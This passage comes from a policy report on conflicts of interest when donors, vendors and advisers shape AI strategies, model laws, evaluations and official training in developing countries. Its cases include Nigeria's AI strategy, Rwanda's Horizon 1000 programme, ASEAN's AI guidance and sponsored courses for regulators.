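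*World Bank Pledges Support for Egypt's Second National AI Strategy Rollout* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the Bank made its pledge in July, with the aims of a competitive digital economy and faster adoption of AI. Outside help with a national strategy is common and need not distort it, but an adviser whose stated aim is faster adoption is poorly placed to tell Egypt that a particular system should wait. If the Bank also lends for the strategy and later reports on its success, it will be adviser, lender and assessor, three of the roles that *Doing Business* showed to be a bad combination.

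Sometimes the Bank's staff both run a project and measure its results. In the Nigerian state of Edo, they helped organise after-school lessons in which pupils used a chatbot under a teacher's supervision. Participants outscored other pupils by 0.31 standard deviations on the study's own final test and by 0.21 on their ordinary end-of-year exam. Both gains are large, and the team chose participants by lottery, which protects strongly against biased results. The gain was about a third smaller on the end-of-year exam, which the team had not written. Some gap is natural because the study's test covered what the project had taught, including digital skills, but the exam is the better guide for a government that wants to know whether schooling improved.

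### Donors' assessments of whole countries

Donors also assess states. A centre at Oxford University developed the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, which covers policy, culture, education, law and technical standards. Assessors place a country at one of five stages on each subject: start-up, formative, established, strategic or dynamic. They rely mainly on workshops where officials, regulators, companies and civil society describe what the country has in place. The centre and its partners, which include the World Bank, have used the model more than 120 times in over 85 countries.

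The British Foreign Office paid to set up the centre, and development banks and donor governments pay for many of the reviews. Countries' scores influence where donors send hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026). Participants therefore have reason to exaggerate the success of an awareness campaign if they want praise, or to exaggerate what is missing if they want a grant. The donor may then supply the remedy for the gaps that the review found.

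There is limited evidence that the reviews make countries safer. Researchers at the Oxford centre have found that internet users tend to have better outcomes in countries with higher maturity, but richer countries do better on both, and it is hard to separate the effect of the reviews from other things that make a government competent. Albayaydh and Flechais cite case studies from Uganda in which progress on paper exceeded progress in practice. Regional reviews using the model covered Costa Rica in 2016 and 2020, before the ransomware attacks of 2022. The attacks do not prove the reviews wrong, since no stage of maturity makes a country immune, but they illustrate why reviewing a country's institutions cannot replace testing its computers.

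Albayaydh and Flechais, who work at Oxford and draw on experience of conducting such reviews, point out that a country can score well for having a data protection law that households cannot use. In one of their examples, a domestic worker in Amman does not know that the living room camera sends pictures to a phone she has never seen. If she found out, she would not know where to complain, and nobody like her attends the workshops.

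UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, offers a similar review for AI. Its 193 member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, and in 2023 the agency published its Readiness Assessment Methodology. A national team answers questions about law, society, the economy, science and education, and technology, and consults people inside and outside government. UNESCO then publishes a report with recommendations. Dozens of countries have used the method, including Chile, Morocco and Indonesia. Funders include Japan, the European Commission, Latin America's development bank CAF and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity.

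UNESCO does not rank the countries, so a government has less to gain from altering an answer than China had in 2017. UNESCO still has a milder conflict of interest, because it wrote the *Recommendation* and wants states to apply it. A country that chose a different and perhaps equally good approach may therefore look unready. But the World Bank notes that the *Recommendation* was the only significant global AI initiative that developing countries took a broad part in shaping, so UNESCO has a better claim to use it as a standard than a donor would have to use its own principles.

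A comparison of seven leading AI readiness indexes, which Albayaydh and Flechais cite, found average correlations between them of only 33 to 47 percent. At those levels, scores on one index explain roughly a tenth to a fifth of the variation in another. A minister can therefore probably find an index that rates the country favourably.

These reviews are still useful for planning. A health ministry may learn from a readiness report that the data protection authority has no engineers, or that no law lets the authority inspect a vendor's records. But the reviews do not examine the chatbot itself, so a high score should not be treated as approval to buy it.

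### The Gates Foundation and OpenAI in Rwanda

Foundations have no shareholders and rarely lend, so they don't face the pressure to approve loans. But they choose which problems to solve and often which technology to use. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million programme of money, technology and technical help for primary health care in Africa. It began in Rwanda and aims to reach 1,000 clinics and the communities around them by 2028.

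Both partners want the programme to succeed. OpenAI supplies the technology and gains users, experience and a reputation in African health care. The foundation wants healthier patients, but it has also publicly backed AI as a way to get them, so a failure would be awkward. Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025. This doesn't show that anyone at the foundation is looking after Microsoft's interests, but Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest covers such circumstances. The simplest remedy is for someone other than the two partners to judge the result.

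The partners did not name an outside evaluator when they announced the programme. Their target is the number of clinics reached, and a clinic can count even if the software goes unused. Pan African Review's *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa’s AI Moment*, an opinion article, argues that there is little evidence that earlier technology programmes in Africa brought participants lasting benefits. It calls for governments to publish the full terms of such partnerships.

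The programme is large enough to settle whether patients recover more often, which the Penda Health study in Nairobi was too small to do. Detecting the half-point difference seen there would take about 25,000 patients in each group. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results because they share the same staff and the same diseases, so a trial that assigns whole clinics needs more people. The number rises by a factor of

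1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients followed at each clinic and ρ measures how alike they are. If evaluators followed 100 patients per clinic and ρ were 0.01, a plausible value, the factor would be 1.99, and each group would need about 50,000 patients. That is 500 clinics with the tool and 500 without it, or exactly the 1,000 that the programme plans to reach.

The partners cannot equip 1,000 clinics in one day, so they could draw lots to decide which ones get the tool first and compare them with those still waiting. No clinic would have to go without the tool permanently. However, staff at clinics on the waiting list may start using a free chatbot on their own phones, which would hide part of the effect, and OpenAI may replace the model halfway through. The World Bank suggests that evaluators track changes in the model alongside changes in the results.

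Rwanda would also need a data collector that does not answer to either partner. Its national university could do this if it had the right to publish and a budget that the partners could not withdraw if early results were disappointing. Rwanda has some bargaining power, because Anthropic signed its own health agreement with the government a month after Horizon 1000 began. The health ministry could ask both companies to accept the same trial and the same outside evaluators. The lottery has to take place before the clinics receive the tool, because once all 1,000 have it there will be no comparison group.

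## Model laws and policies drafted with outside help

A trial in 1,000 clinics helps a government only if a law or policy specifies what officials must do with a bad result. Governments often get drafts of these laws and policies from outside as well, sometimes from the same companies and donors that supply the systems.

A health ministry that needs a regulation on medical chatbots can adopt a model law, a ready-made text offered to several states, almost word for word. It can also rewrite the model law's definitions and penalties to suit its own courts and clinics. Or it can let an interested party write the regulation, for example by accepting the vendor's offer to send a draft within days.

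Whoever drafts a law has most influence over what it leaves out. A vendor could define a regulated system as one that makes medical decisions "without human involvement". The duties that follow might look strict, but none would apply to a chatbot whose advice a nurse can in theory overrule. Officials can dispute any clause in the draft, but they need to know the subject well to notice a missing one. Governments already refuse drafts from the tobacco industry for similar reasons.

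### Copied laws and copied institutions

The best-known evidence on borrowed law comes from *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), by Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard. The paper compares how well legal institutions worked in 49 countries, using ratings of court efficiency, corruption and other matters. It separates countries that developed their own legal order from those that imported one. It counts an importer as receptive if it adapted the law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the basic principles, as British settlers in Australia did.

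Countries that had imported law without adapting it or being familiar with it had weaker institutions. The way the law arrived mattered more than whether it came from England, France or Germany. It affected national income indirectly, by weakening institutions. The proposed explanation is that laws need local demand. If citizens don't bring cases under a law and lawyers don't learn it, nobody has much reason to spend money enforcing it or to correct its faults.

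Many of the unreceptive importers were colonies, and colonial rule damaged institutions in other ways, so the study can't fully separate the two causes. It also covers general legal systems, many of them imported in the nineteenth century. It gives a ministry reason to expect trouble with an AI law that nobody in the country asked for, but no estimate of how much.

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe a related problem, which they call isomorphic mimicry. A government can copy the form of a successful institution, with its statute, board and logo, without being able to do what the institution does, much as some harmless snakes have evolved the colours of poisonous ones. Donors encourage this because they can easily see whether a country has passed a law, but not whether anyone enforces it. In Uganda, an often-cited example, the American non-profit Global Integrity once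 scored the country's anti-corruption laws at 99 out of 100, and its practice far lower.

A readiness review like UNESCO's could give a government credit for creating an AI regulator even if the regulator had no engineers. But a copied institution can become effective over time. Senegal's data protection law borrows a good deal from the French one, and the country's data protection authority enforces it, as its refusal of workplace facial recognition shows.

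### The cybercrime model laws

With European Commission funding, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, ran a project from 2008 to harmonise technology laws in African, Caribbean and Pacific states. The project produced model laws on cybercrime for the Caribbean and southern Africa and a similar text for the Pacific, and sent experts to help governments turn them into national bills.

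In 2014 the Council of Europe, the human rights body responsible for the Budapest Convention, published a critical review of these ITU texts. Zahid Jamil, a Pakistani barrister, wrote it for the committee of states that had joined the convention. He found that the texts left out some elements of the convention's offences and powers and added others, which could hinder the police cooperation the convention is meant to support.

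The Council of Europe had an interest in this conclusion, since it promotes the convention as the standard for national laws and the ITU's texts competed with it. The European Union funded both the ITU's project and the Council of Europe's own programme of help with cybercrime laws. Still, this is a fairly good example of the rivalry that Milgrom and Roberts describe. Anyone could check the criticism by comparing the two documents, but it came after the project had ended and some governments had begun drafting.

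Adoption was uneven. Tanzania and Eswatini both had help from the project, but Tanzania passed a cybercrime act in 2015 and Eswatini did not pass one until 2022, about nine years after the project ended. In Trinidad and Tobago, another of the project's target countries, cybercrime bills from 2014, 2015 and 2017 all failed to become law. Delay might reflect weak demand, ordinary politics or sensible doubts about the text, so the dates alone don't show that the model laws were bad.

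What a government adds to a model law may serve its own interests instead of its citizens', although Berkowitz and his colleagues treat adaptation as a sign of a healthier transplant. Tanzania's act, for example, includes an offence of publishing false information that was not in the southern African model, and the authorities have used it against critics of the government.

### Medicine patents under the Bangui Agreement

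Most French-speaking states in West and Central Africa share one patent office, OAPI, in Cameroon. The Bangui Agreement, which set it up, also serves as their common patent law. The members revised the agreement in 1999, and the new version took effect in 2002.

World trade rules at the time gave the poorest countries until 2006 to introduce such patents, and in 2001 trade ministers agreed to extend the deadline for medicines to 2016. Most OAPI members were in this group, but the revised agreement bound them straight away. It also restricted two ways of getting cheaper medicines that trade rules left open. Members could freely import patented medicines sold more cheaply in another country only if that country was in the OAPI region. A compulsory licence, which lets someone use a patent without the owner's consent, could not cover imports, although few members had factories that could make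 the medicines.

The dispute is about who recommended this. Health campaigners blamed the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, which had advised OAPI on the revision. Carolyn Deere's *The Implementation Game* (2008) also describes OAPI's close ties to the French patent office. WIPO responded that it advises governments at their request and explains the choices trade rules allow, but doesn't make the decision.

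The advisers' interests are easy to see. WIPO gets most of its income from fees paid by patent and trademark applicants, and OAPI's staff also depend on fees, largely from foreign companies. But WIPO normally keeps its legal advice confidential, so outsiders can't compare it with what the states signed.

The early start also has a simpler explanation, which is that all members share one law. Cameroon, Gabon and Côte d'Ivoire were not in the poorest group and had to meet the trade rules by 2000, so the poorest members received the same patent rules as their richer neighbours. This doesn't explain why the members gave up cheaper imports, which even Cameroon was free to allow. It is reasonable to suspect the advisers' influence in that choice. A low-capacity state that joins a regional AI law could likewise be bound by rules written for its neighbours' situation.

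### Nigeria's AI strategy

At least 20 African countries have published AI strategies or policy frameworks, and Nigeria's is one of the better documented. In April 2024 the government brought about 120 experts to Abuja for four days and divided them into eight groups, including one on safety and regulation. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026), a progress report from the government's AI centre, gives the drafters' own account. Bosun Tijani, the responsible minister, calls the strategy "a collective effort, led by government", with contributions from universities, industry, Nigerians abroad and global partners.

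At the end of the workshop, Tijani announced $3.5 million to start implementing the strategy. Accounts differ on who provided it. According to Inside Business' *Nigeria's AI Strategy Receives $3.5m Seed Funding*, $1.5 million was direct funding and $2 million was an investment in a pilot by 21st Century Technologies, a Nigerian company. Gentech News' *Nigeria Secures $3.5Mn Seed Fund For AI Strategy Projects* quotes the minister giving the same $2 million figure. But Ozibo (2025), in *Funding gap threatens Nigeria's AI growth despite strong implementation*, which summarises a report on African AI policy, attributes the whole sum to UNDP, UNESCO, Meta, Google and Microsoft.

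The earlier version is more credible because it comes from the minister's own speech. The remaining $1.5 million probably came from Luminate, the foundation set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Nairametrics' *Nigeria set to launch another $1.5 million AI support fund* (2024) reports that after the workshop Luminate promised that amount, over three years, to the three Nigerian organisations running the AI Collective network. Inside Business also reports that partners are funding the Collective for three years.

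If it is the same money, Google, Meta and Microsoft may have contributed no cash to the $3.5 million. But in October 2024 the minister described $1.5 million from Luminate as "additional", according to Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria's move after Google's AI fund* (2024), which suggests the money was separate. No account gives a share for any of the three companies, but all the accounts name them as partners, so their help may have come as staff time.

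Luminate also supported the workshop itself. Its interests differ from the companies', since it has funded campaigns for tighter rules on technology firms.

### Who appears in the Nigerian text

The draft that Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy published in August 2024 thanks two Nigerian organisations, three public bodies and unnamed "other stakeholders". It doesn't thank any foreign company. The final version, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, came out in September 2025 and is much more open. It lists 151 contributors with their employers:

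| Employer | Entries in the list |
|---|---|
| Data Science Nigeria | 9 |
| Huawei | 7 |
| Meta | 5 |
| Microsoft | 5 |
| Amazon | 3 |
| Google | 2 |
| Luminate | 2 |
| 21st Century Technologies | 1 |

The five foreign technology companies account for 22 entries, or about 15 percent. Critics of the strategy, such as Pan African Review, tend to name Google, Meta and Microsoft, but Huawei had more people on the list than any other foreign company. The list doesn't match people to chapters, so it is unclear whether any of the 22 wrote a safety duty.

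Google's influence is nevertheless on record. The ministry's draft summarises Google's *AI Sprinters*, a report for developing countries, and states that its four recommendations "guide the Nigerian AI strategy". The first is that governments should adopt cloud-first policies completely, and the fourth is "AI-enabling regulation". Google sells cloud computing and would be subject to the regulation. The ministry lists the report in its references but doesn't mention Google's interest in the advice.

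The draft's safety proposals don't look like Google's work, though. The ministry wanted an independent body to enforce ethical standards and review individual uses of AI, and a method for assessing the ethics of projects before deployment. It also preferred Nigerian hardware and software, to reduce dependence on foreign technology. A company trying to weaken the rules would be unlikely to suggest any of these.

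A stronger criticism is that the government has little means of carrying out the proposals. The implementation chapter in the 2024 draft has four headings, on governance, milestones, monitoring and funding, with no text under them. More than a year later, the report that Ozibo summarises still found that the strategy had no dedicated budget or statutory backing and relied on outside partners. Light duties would suit the companies, but Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock's explanation fits this evidence better than capture. The government produced what a national strategy is supposed to contain before it had the money or legal powers to carry it out.

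The draft's risk chapter shows that copying can introduce errors even when no one stands to gain from them. The chapter relies heavily on NIST's AI risk framework and on PwC, KPMG and McKinsey, which sell advice on AI risk. The ministry lists six characteristics of a trustworthy system and attributes them to NIST, but NIST lists seven, and the ministry left out "safe". NIST also calls for developers to manage harmful bias, which the ministry changed to having none, a standard no system is likely to meet. An inspector using this draft as a checklist could approve a chatbot without checking whether it was safe.

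The drafters were also close to some of the companies. In September 2024, a month after the draft appeared, Olubunmi Ajala, the head of NCAIR, co-signed a post on Google's blog announcing a joint fund of 100 million naira for start-ups (Aiyegbusi and Ajala, 2024, *Calling the Next Generation of AI Innovators*). The final strategy credits Ajala with its "modelling". Google has since committed $2.1 million to training and digital safety in support of the strategy, according to Balogun's *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future*. Microsoft was involved before the drafting began. It launched an advisory group on AI in Nigeria with UNDP in November 2023, according to OECD records.

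Joint programmes are an ordinary part of such an official's job, and nothing suggests that Ajala changed the text for Google. Under Thompson's definition, these ties are still a reason to read the clauses that affect Google more carefully. The clearest example is the recommendation on cloud computing, which is not a safety duty.

### The Tony Blair Institute

Nigeria's draft also cites the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's organisation, which advises governments around the world. The institute had classed Nigeria as a "Rising Giant" in computing power, the third of seven levels, and the ministry used this as evidence that the country lacks computing capacity.

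The institute's main funder is Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud computing. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, found in 2025 that Ellison's foundation had given or pledged the institute at least £257 million. Advice to build more computing capacity is therefore good for Ellison's business, whether or not it is good for Nigeria. The institute denies that it promotes Oracle.

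Some of the institute's advice goes against Oracle's interest. In an iAfrica article based on a report by the news site Rest of World, the institute's Tay PeiChin warns that governments can become locked in to a vendor if they build their own data centres and then pay an outside company to run them. Oracle is working with a Kenyan data centre company on a public cloud region in Kenya. But in the same article, the institute's Hilda Barasa points out that several African AI projects take grants from Meta and run on Google Cloud. Meta and Google are both rivals or potential rivals of Oracle.

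The Nigerian draft cites the institute only as a source on computing power, and none of the draft's safety duties can be traced to it. Any link between the advice it gives and Oracle's interests would be easier to test in countries where the institute's staff work inside ministries, if those ministries published the advice.

### The ASEAN guide

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance in February 2024. Four months earlier, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023) reported that ASEAN had been sending a confidential draft to technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for comment. The draft guidance was voluntary and, unlike the EU's AI Act, did not list any uses of AI as too risky to allow. An IBM executive welcomed how closely it matched the American NIST framework.

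The draft was already voluntary and banned no uses when Reuters saw it, while the companies were still being asked for feedback. Although the final rules were light, and the companies had an interest in light rules and a chance to ask for them, their comments can't have produced these features unless they had been consulted earlier. Publishing the draft together with the comments would have shown whether the companies influenced the rules.

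ASEAN can't make laws, and all its policies are voluntary. Officials from three member countries told Reuters that the EU had regulated too early, before anyone fully understood the harms and benefits. "We still want innovation," one said. Like the companies, EU officials had tried to influence policy in the region, touring it that year to promote their own rules.

Singapore's influence on ASEAN's AI guidance is easier to trace. The law firm Linklaters notes in *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics* that ASEAN's guide has the same core components as the model framework Singapore published in 2020. Two of the six case studies in the final guide (ASEAN, 2024) come from Singapore's government. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, finds in *Launch of Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* that ASEAN's later guide on generative AI makes recommendations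 generally similar to Singapore's.

A government that borrows a neighbour's framework may also import whatever outside influence shaped it. Singapore's advisory council on AI ethics, created in 2018, included people from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. If Laos or Cambodia borrowed Singapore's framework, they would have more trouble than Singapore finding out what influence had shaped it.

The consultation may also have been lopsided. Wang (2024), in *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation*, found no public sign that any Chinese company had received the draft, although China is ASEAN's largest trading partner. Wang nonetheless thinks the guide serves the region's own interests and doesn't side with any great power. Companies stayed involved after publication, with Microsoft serving as "knowledge partner" of a June 2024 event promoting the guide, according to a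 business bulletin from ASEAN (2024).

Lobbying is easier to see in Brazil, because its senators amended a bill in public. An early version classed social media recommendation algorithms as high-risk, and a later version did not. Pan African Review attributes the change to lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google. Anyone can compare the two versions to see which duty was removed, but establishing why still requires knowing who met whom.

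### El Salvador's classrooms

In December 2025 xAI agreed to put its chatbot Grok into more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years, reaching over a million pupils. The company also promised to work with the government to produce "frameworks to guide responsible AI use in classrooms globally" (xAI, 2025). The vendor would thus help write the standards for judging its own product, both in El Salvador and in other countries.

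The interest here is plain, but the announcement contains no rules that could show its influence. It doesn't specify who will write the frameworks, whether teachers or parents will comment on them, or whether they could include a finding that Grok is unsuitable for young children. Such a finding is conceivable, since the Philippines briefly blocked Grok over sexual images.

President Nayib Bukele is enthusiastic about the project, calling El Salvador "a testbed for innovation" in xAI's announcement. According to Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* (2025), he also made the country the first to accept bitcoin as legal tender. So there is local demand for the project at the top of government, but Berkowitz and his colleagues would want to know about demand among the people who have to use the rules, in this case teachers.

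In August 2026 Bukele was still promising "fantastic news" about Grok in schools, as Martínez (2026) reports in *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*. El Salvador can also draw on a school reform backed by the World Bank, which started with ten schools in 2024, before the agreement with xAI, and is now bringing AI tutors to 1,000, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). Teachers from the first ten schools could draft a classroom framework based on what went wrong there, and xAI could then comment on the draft.

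### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa's government withdrew its published draft AI policy in April 2026 because AI tools used to help write it had invented some of the citations, iAfrica reports.

The mistake doesn't seem to have helped the companies that make such tools. The draft identified dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, as did drafts from Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya. An invented citation means that readers can't check the reasons for the safety duties, and that officials published the text without looking up its sources. It isn't evidence that anyone slanted those duties.

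A librarian could have checked the reference list in a few days, without help from AI engineers, and would have found that some of the works did not exist. The librarian could also look up who paid for the real ones.

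## Training of officials by companies and donors

Officials usually need some training in AI to read a vendor's test report, though a librarian can check a reference list without any. Companies, foreign governments and charities offer this training free.

Suppose the chatbot's vendor pays for a three-day course for the health ministry's staff. The lecturers know their subject and never mention the product. They describe "adoption" as the goal and rules as "barriers" to it. All five of their case studies are hospitals where AI worked. Their list of risks includes bias and privacy but not the cost of leaving a supplier. Over dinner, an engineer explains things clearly to the official who will run the purchase, and the official saves her number. Six months later, the official writes the tender using the course's vocabulary, examples and list of risks, and calls the engineer when stuck, though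 nobody has asked for a favour.

### Cultural capture

The American legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this kind of influence cultural capture. It works through unstated shared understandings and can lead to the same decisions as bribery would. Kwak wanted to explain why bank regulators had loosened so many rules before the crisis that began in 2007. He argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as similar to themselves, people of higher status, and people they know socially. In 2010, when staff of a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of them. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the institution's regulator.

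An official who changes her mind because of evidence and argument has learned something. Under cultural capture, she accepts an argument from a lecturer she likes that she would have questioned from a stranger. The choice of examples can mislead her even if she reasons well, as when a course presents five accurate case studies of AI in hospitals but omits the hospitals where it failed. A fairly good sign of ordinary learning is that she can use what she was taught to criticize the trainer, for instance by failing the vendor's chatbot on the course's checklist.

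Cultural capture is very hard to prove, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs. Kwak (2016) concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, but argues that a government that ignores the possibility of cultural capture will protect itself only against bribes.

### Forty years of telecoms courses

In 1982 the American government and communications industry set up the United States Telecommunications Training Institute (USTTI) to teach officials from developing countries. It charges no tuition. According to USTTI, 9,430 people from 171 countries had graduated by 2016, and its *About Us* page now gives a total above 10,000. In 2016 the 17 corporate board members, including AT&T, Ericsson, Google and Microsoft, each paid $35,000 a year towards overheads and provided at least one course. The head of the American communications regulator also sat on the board.

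USTTI promises no trade shows, propaganda or quid pro quos. It may well keep that promise, but cultural capture can happen without any of these. USTTI's *Graduations* reports that AT&T had taught 64 courses to 951 officials by 2018. One session that year covered what a policymaker should consider when evaluating a new cable system, a subject in which AT&T has its own interests as a network operator. USTTI's directors include the head of global licensing for Amazon's satellite internet project, whose job involves getting permission from regulators.

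USTTI also reports that its alumni chaired or vice-chaired delegations from 48 countries at three ITU conferences between 2012 and 2015. This is good evidence of the training's reach but weak evidence of its influence, because promising officials are likely to be chosen for both courses and delegations. The 48 countries include Russia, which opposed the United States at the 2012 conference over the ITU's role in governing the internet.

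GSMA, the mobile operators' association, has run free courses for regulators since 2013. Its *2020–2021 Course Catalogue* (2020) lists 16, including useful ones on disaster response and protecting children online. In the course on taxing mobile companies, officials consider "how over-taxation of the sector can be rolled back to everyone's benefit", though a finance ministry might reasonably want to discuss first whether the sector is over-taxed. *GSMA courses* (McKnight, 2026) repeats GSMA's own figure of over 10,000 people trained, from more than 180 countries.

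The catalogue also contains the clearest evidence that the courses affect decisions. Imad Memon, then head of licensing at Pakistan's telecoms regulator, took the course on radio spectrum while working on the 15-year renewal of three mobile licences. He said his team had based its recommendations on best practices suggested in the course. The operators' association had thus helped to supply the criteria for renewing operators' licences. Operators were still dissatisfied with the price the government then set, and went to court over it.

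GSMA has been open about what it gains from working with universities, development banks and regulators' associations. A presentation in *Partnerships in Capacity Building* by Exelby, GSMA's head of international relations, lists reputation, "third party endorsement", contacts and alumni among the reasons to do so. But GSMA and USTTI mostly publish head counts, testimonials and satisfaction figures, and readers can't tell from these what officials would have decided without the courses.

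### What courses did to judges and doctors

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) measures the effect of a similar course on American federal judges. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute taught judges economics for two weeks at a beachside hotel, with all expenses covered. Business foundations and corporations provided much of the money. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended. For years the course had more applicants than places and admitted them in order of application, so when a judge attended depended partly on luck. The paper uses this variation in timing to compare judges' decisions before and after the course.

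Judges who had attended the course used more economic language in their opinions, though the effect faded. They also voted against labour and environmental regulators about 16 percentage points more often. Those in the lower courts sent more offenders to prison, but the increase was much smaller for drug crimes. Milton Friedman, who lectured on the course, favoured legalising drugs, so the judges may have picked up some of the teachers' own views.

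The size of these effects is uncertain. In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes on regulation were already shifting before the course, and the effect on those votes depends on giving more weight to courts and years with more cases.

Ash and colleagues think economics persuaded the judges because it is a rigorous social science, which would mean the judges were learning in the ordinary way. This is probably part of the explanation, and judges of both parties praised the teaching. But attendance did not increase judges' use of statistical language, so they seem to have picked up the concepts but not the tools for checking them. One regular instructor recalled that the organisers kept liberal economists to harmless topics such as supply and demand, so a list of lecturers can look balanced even when the choice of topics is not.

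Drug companies' courses for doctors promote particular products. In one American study, James Orlowski and Leon Wateska tracked a hospital's use of two drugs before and after the maker took doctors to seminars at resorts. Average use of one drug rose from 81 units to 272, and use of the other rose from 34 to 87. Comparable hospitals around the country showed no such increase. Most of the doctors had said beforehand that the trip would not affect their prescribing.

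The review *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* also covers a survey in which generics made up 83 percent of prescriptions by doctors who had never attended sponsored courses and 76 percent by doctors who had. It is unclear whether the courses caused the difference, since doctors who distrust drug companies may both avoid the courses and prefer generics. The reviewers judged the survey to be at high risk of bias.

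The wider evidence on drug promotion is similar. *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 58 studies, only two of them randomised trials, and found no evidence that information from companies improved prescribing. The review excluded courses that companies fund through unrestricted grants, where the sponsor has less control, so its findings may not apply to them.

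These doctors choose between named drugs many times a week, usually alone, whereas a ministry may buy one medical chatbot in five years, with lawyers and a finance department involved. A course may therefore have less effect on any one purchase, but that purchase affects every patient who uses the chatbot. Most AI courses for officials are also online. This removes the resort and the dinners, and with them much of the social side of cultural capture, but the sponsor may still choose the examples.

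### AI courses for officials

The largest programme of this kind is the Government AI Campus, run by Apolitical, a British company that teaches civil servants online. The Rockefeller Foundation and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, paid for its start in 2023. Google.org added $5 million the following year, according to Tech.eu's *Apolitical granted $5M from Google.org for government AI training* (2024). Some of that money was for Apolitical to brief senior decision-makers. By its own count, Apolitical (2026) has trained 500,000 public servants in 163 countries, and 75 percent say they are more confident using AI tools. The United Arab Emirates has made one course compulsory for all 54,000 of its federal staff.

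In September 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) joined Google and Apolitical in offering free AI training to officials across Africa, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026). Google also sells AI to governments, which gives the training programme a conflict of interest. Three months earlier the Philippines had announced that it would equip public servants with Google's Gemini tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Philippine government taps Google Cloud to deploy AI agents* (2026).

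OpenAI is more direct about its purpose. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who heads OpenAI for Countries, presents training and certificates as ways to deepen a country's use of AI. His *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) compares countries by how much of the models' advanced reasoning each person uses. By that measure, a ministry that tested a chatbot and rejected it for good reasons would count as lagging. Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic also includes training for public servants. Microsoft is still on the board of USTTI, which now also teaches AI.

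China's World Internet Conference held a course for foreign officials with GSMA in Shanghai in June 2025. China Daily (2025) reports that participants would then attend the opening and exhibition of a mobile industry trade fair, which USTTI's promise would rule out. GSMA's partnerships director, Sarah Gaffney, spoke at the course and is also a director of USTTI. An official who hoped to balance American and Chinese training could therefore hear from GSMA in both places.

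The published outlines of three AI courses involving GSMA give some idea of what officials learn about turning down or replacing a supplier.

| Course | Testing a system | Refusing a system | Switching supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMA course for regulators, May 2026 | Strengths and limits of AI, with no practical test listed | The EU's AI Act and its risk-based approach | Not listed |
| GSMA and UNDP in Cairo, February 2026 | A tool for judging an institution's own readiness | Regulatory approaches in general | Not listed |
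| World Internet Conference and GSMA in Shanghai, June 2025 | Not listed | Governance principles and policy frameworks | Not listed |

GSMA's *Mobile Connectivity and the AI Revolution* (2026) describes a one-day course, which is too short for much practical work, though lecturers may cover more than the outline lists. The Cairo course, described in the same report, lasted two days and drew officials from five countries. Its readiness tool helps a ministry find out whether it is ready for AI, but the outline does not cover whether a particular system is ready for the ministry's patients.

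AI Safety Asia, which runs courses of two to four days in Indonesia, does not sell AI systems, so it has less reason than a vendor to leave out the option of refusing one. But as a charity concerned with AI safety, it may spend more time on the dangers of advanced models than on a clinic's need for any help it can get, and officials should notice its choice of examples too.

### A test for capacity-building

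After a course, a ministry can tell whether it was capacity-building or marketing by checking whether it can do a step of an assessment that it couldn't do before, and whether it needs the trainer less. Apolitical's figure of 75 percent measures neither. An official who feels more confident but still can't read a test report may be worse off, because she will ask fewer questions.

A ministry can measure directly whether a course teaches officials to find faults in a test report. Before the course, it gives each official a report with six planted faults, such as a pass mark chosen after the results came in, and afterwards a different report with six more. The United States Telecommunications Training Institute (USTTI) has had more than ten applications for each place, so organisers of a popular course could choose participants by lottery and also test the applicants who were not selected.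 If untrained officials find two faults on average and trained officials find four, with a standard deviation of 1.5, ten people in each group would be enough to detect the difference about four times out of five.

The same officials could also score two equally good bids, one under the sponsor's name and the other under a rival's, with the names swapped for half of the officials. If trained officials favour the sponsor's bid more than untrained ones do, the course worked partly as marketing, whether or not the lecturers intended it. This test would need more officials than measuring the gain in skill, because the bias is probably smaller.

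It takes longer to see whether officials have become less dependent on the trainer. A year after the course, the ministry could check whether its staff had assessed their next contract without calling the trainer, and whether they could teach a new colleague. GSMA's partnership with ESMT, a telecoms school in Dakar, reduces this dependence only in part. GSMA trains the school's professors to teach its courses, and they include the material in their own. The region then needs fewer GSMA lecturers, but its officials still learn from GSMA's case studies. Pakistan's licensing team similarly used the course to complete real work, but took its criteria from the operators' association.

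### Staff who leave

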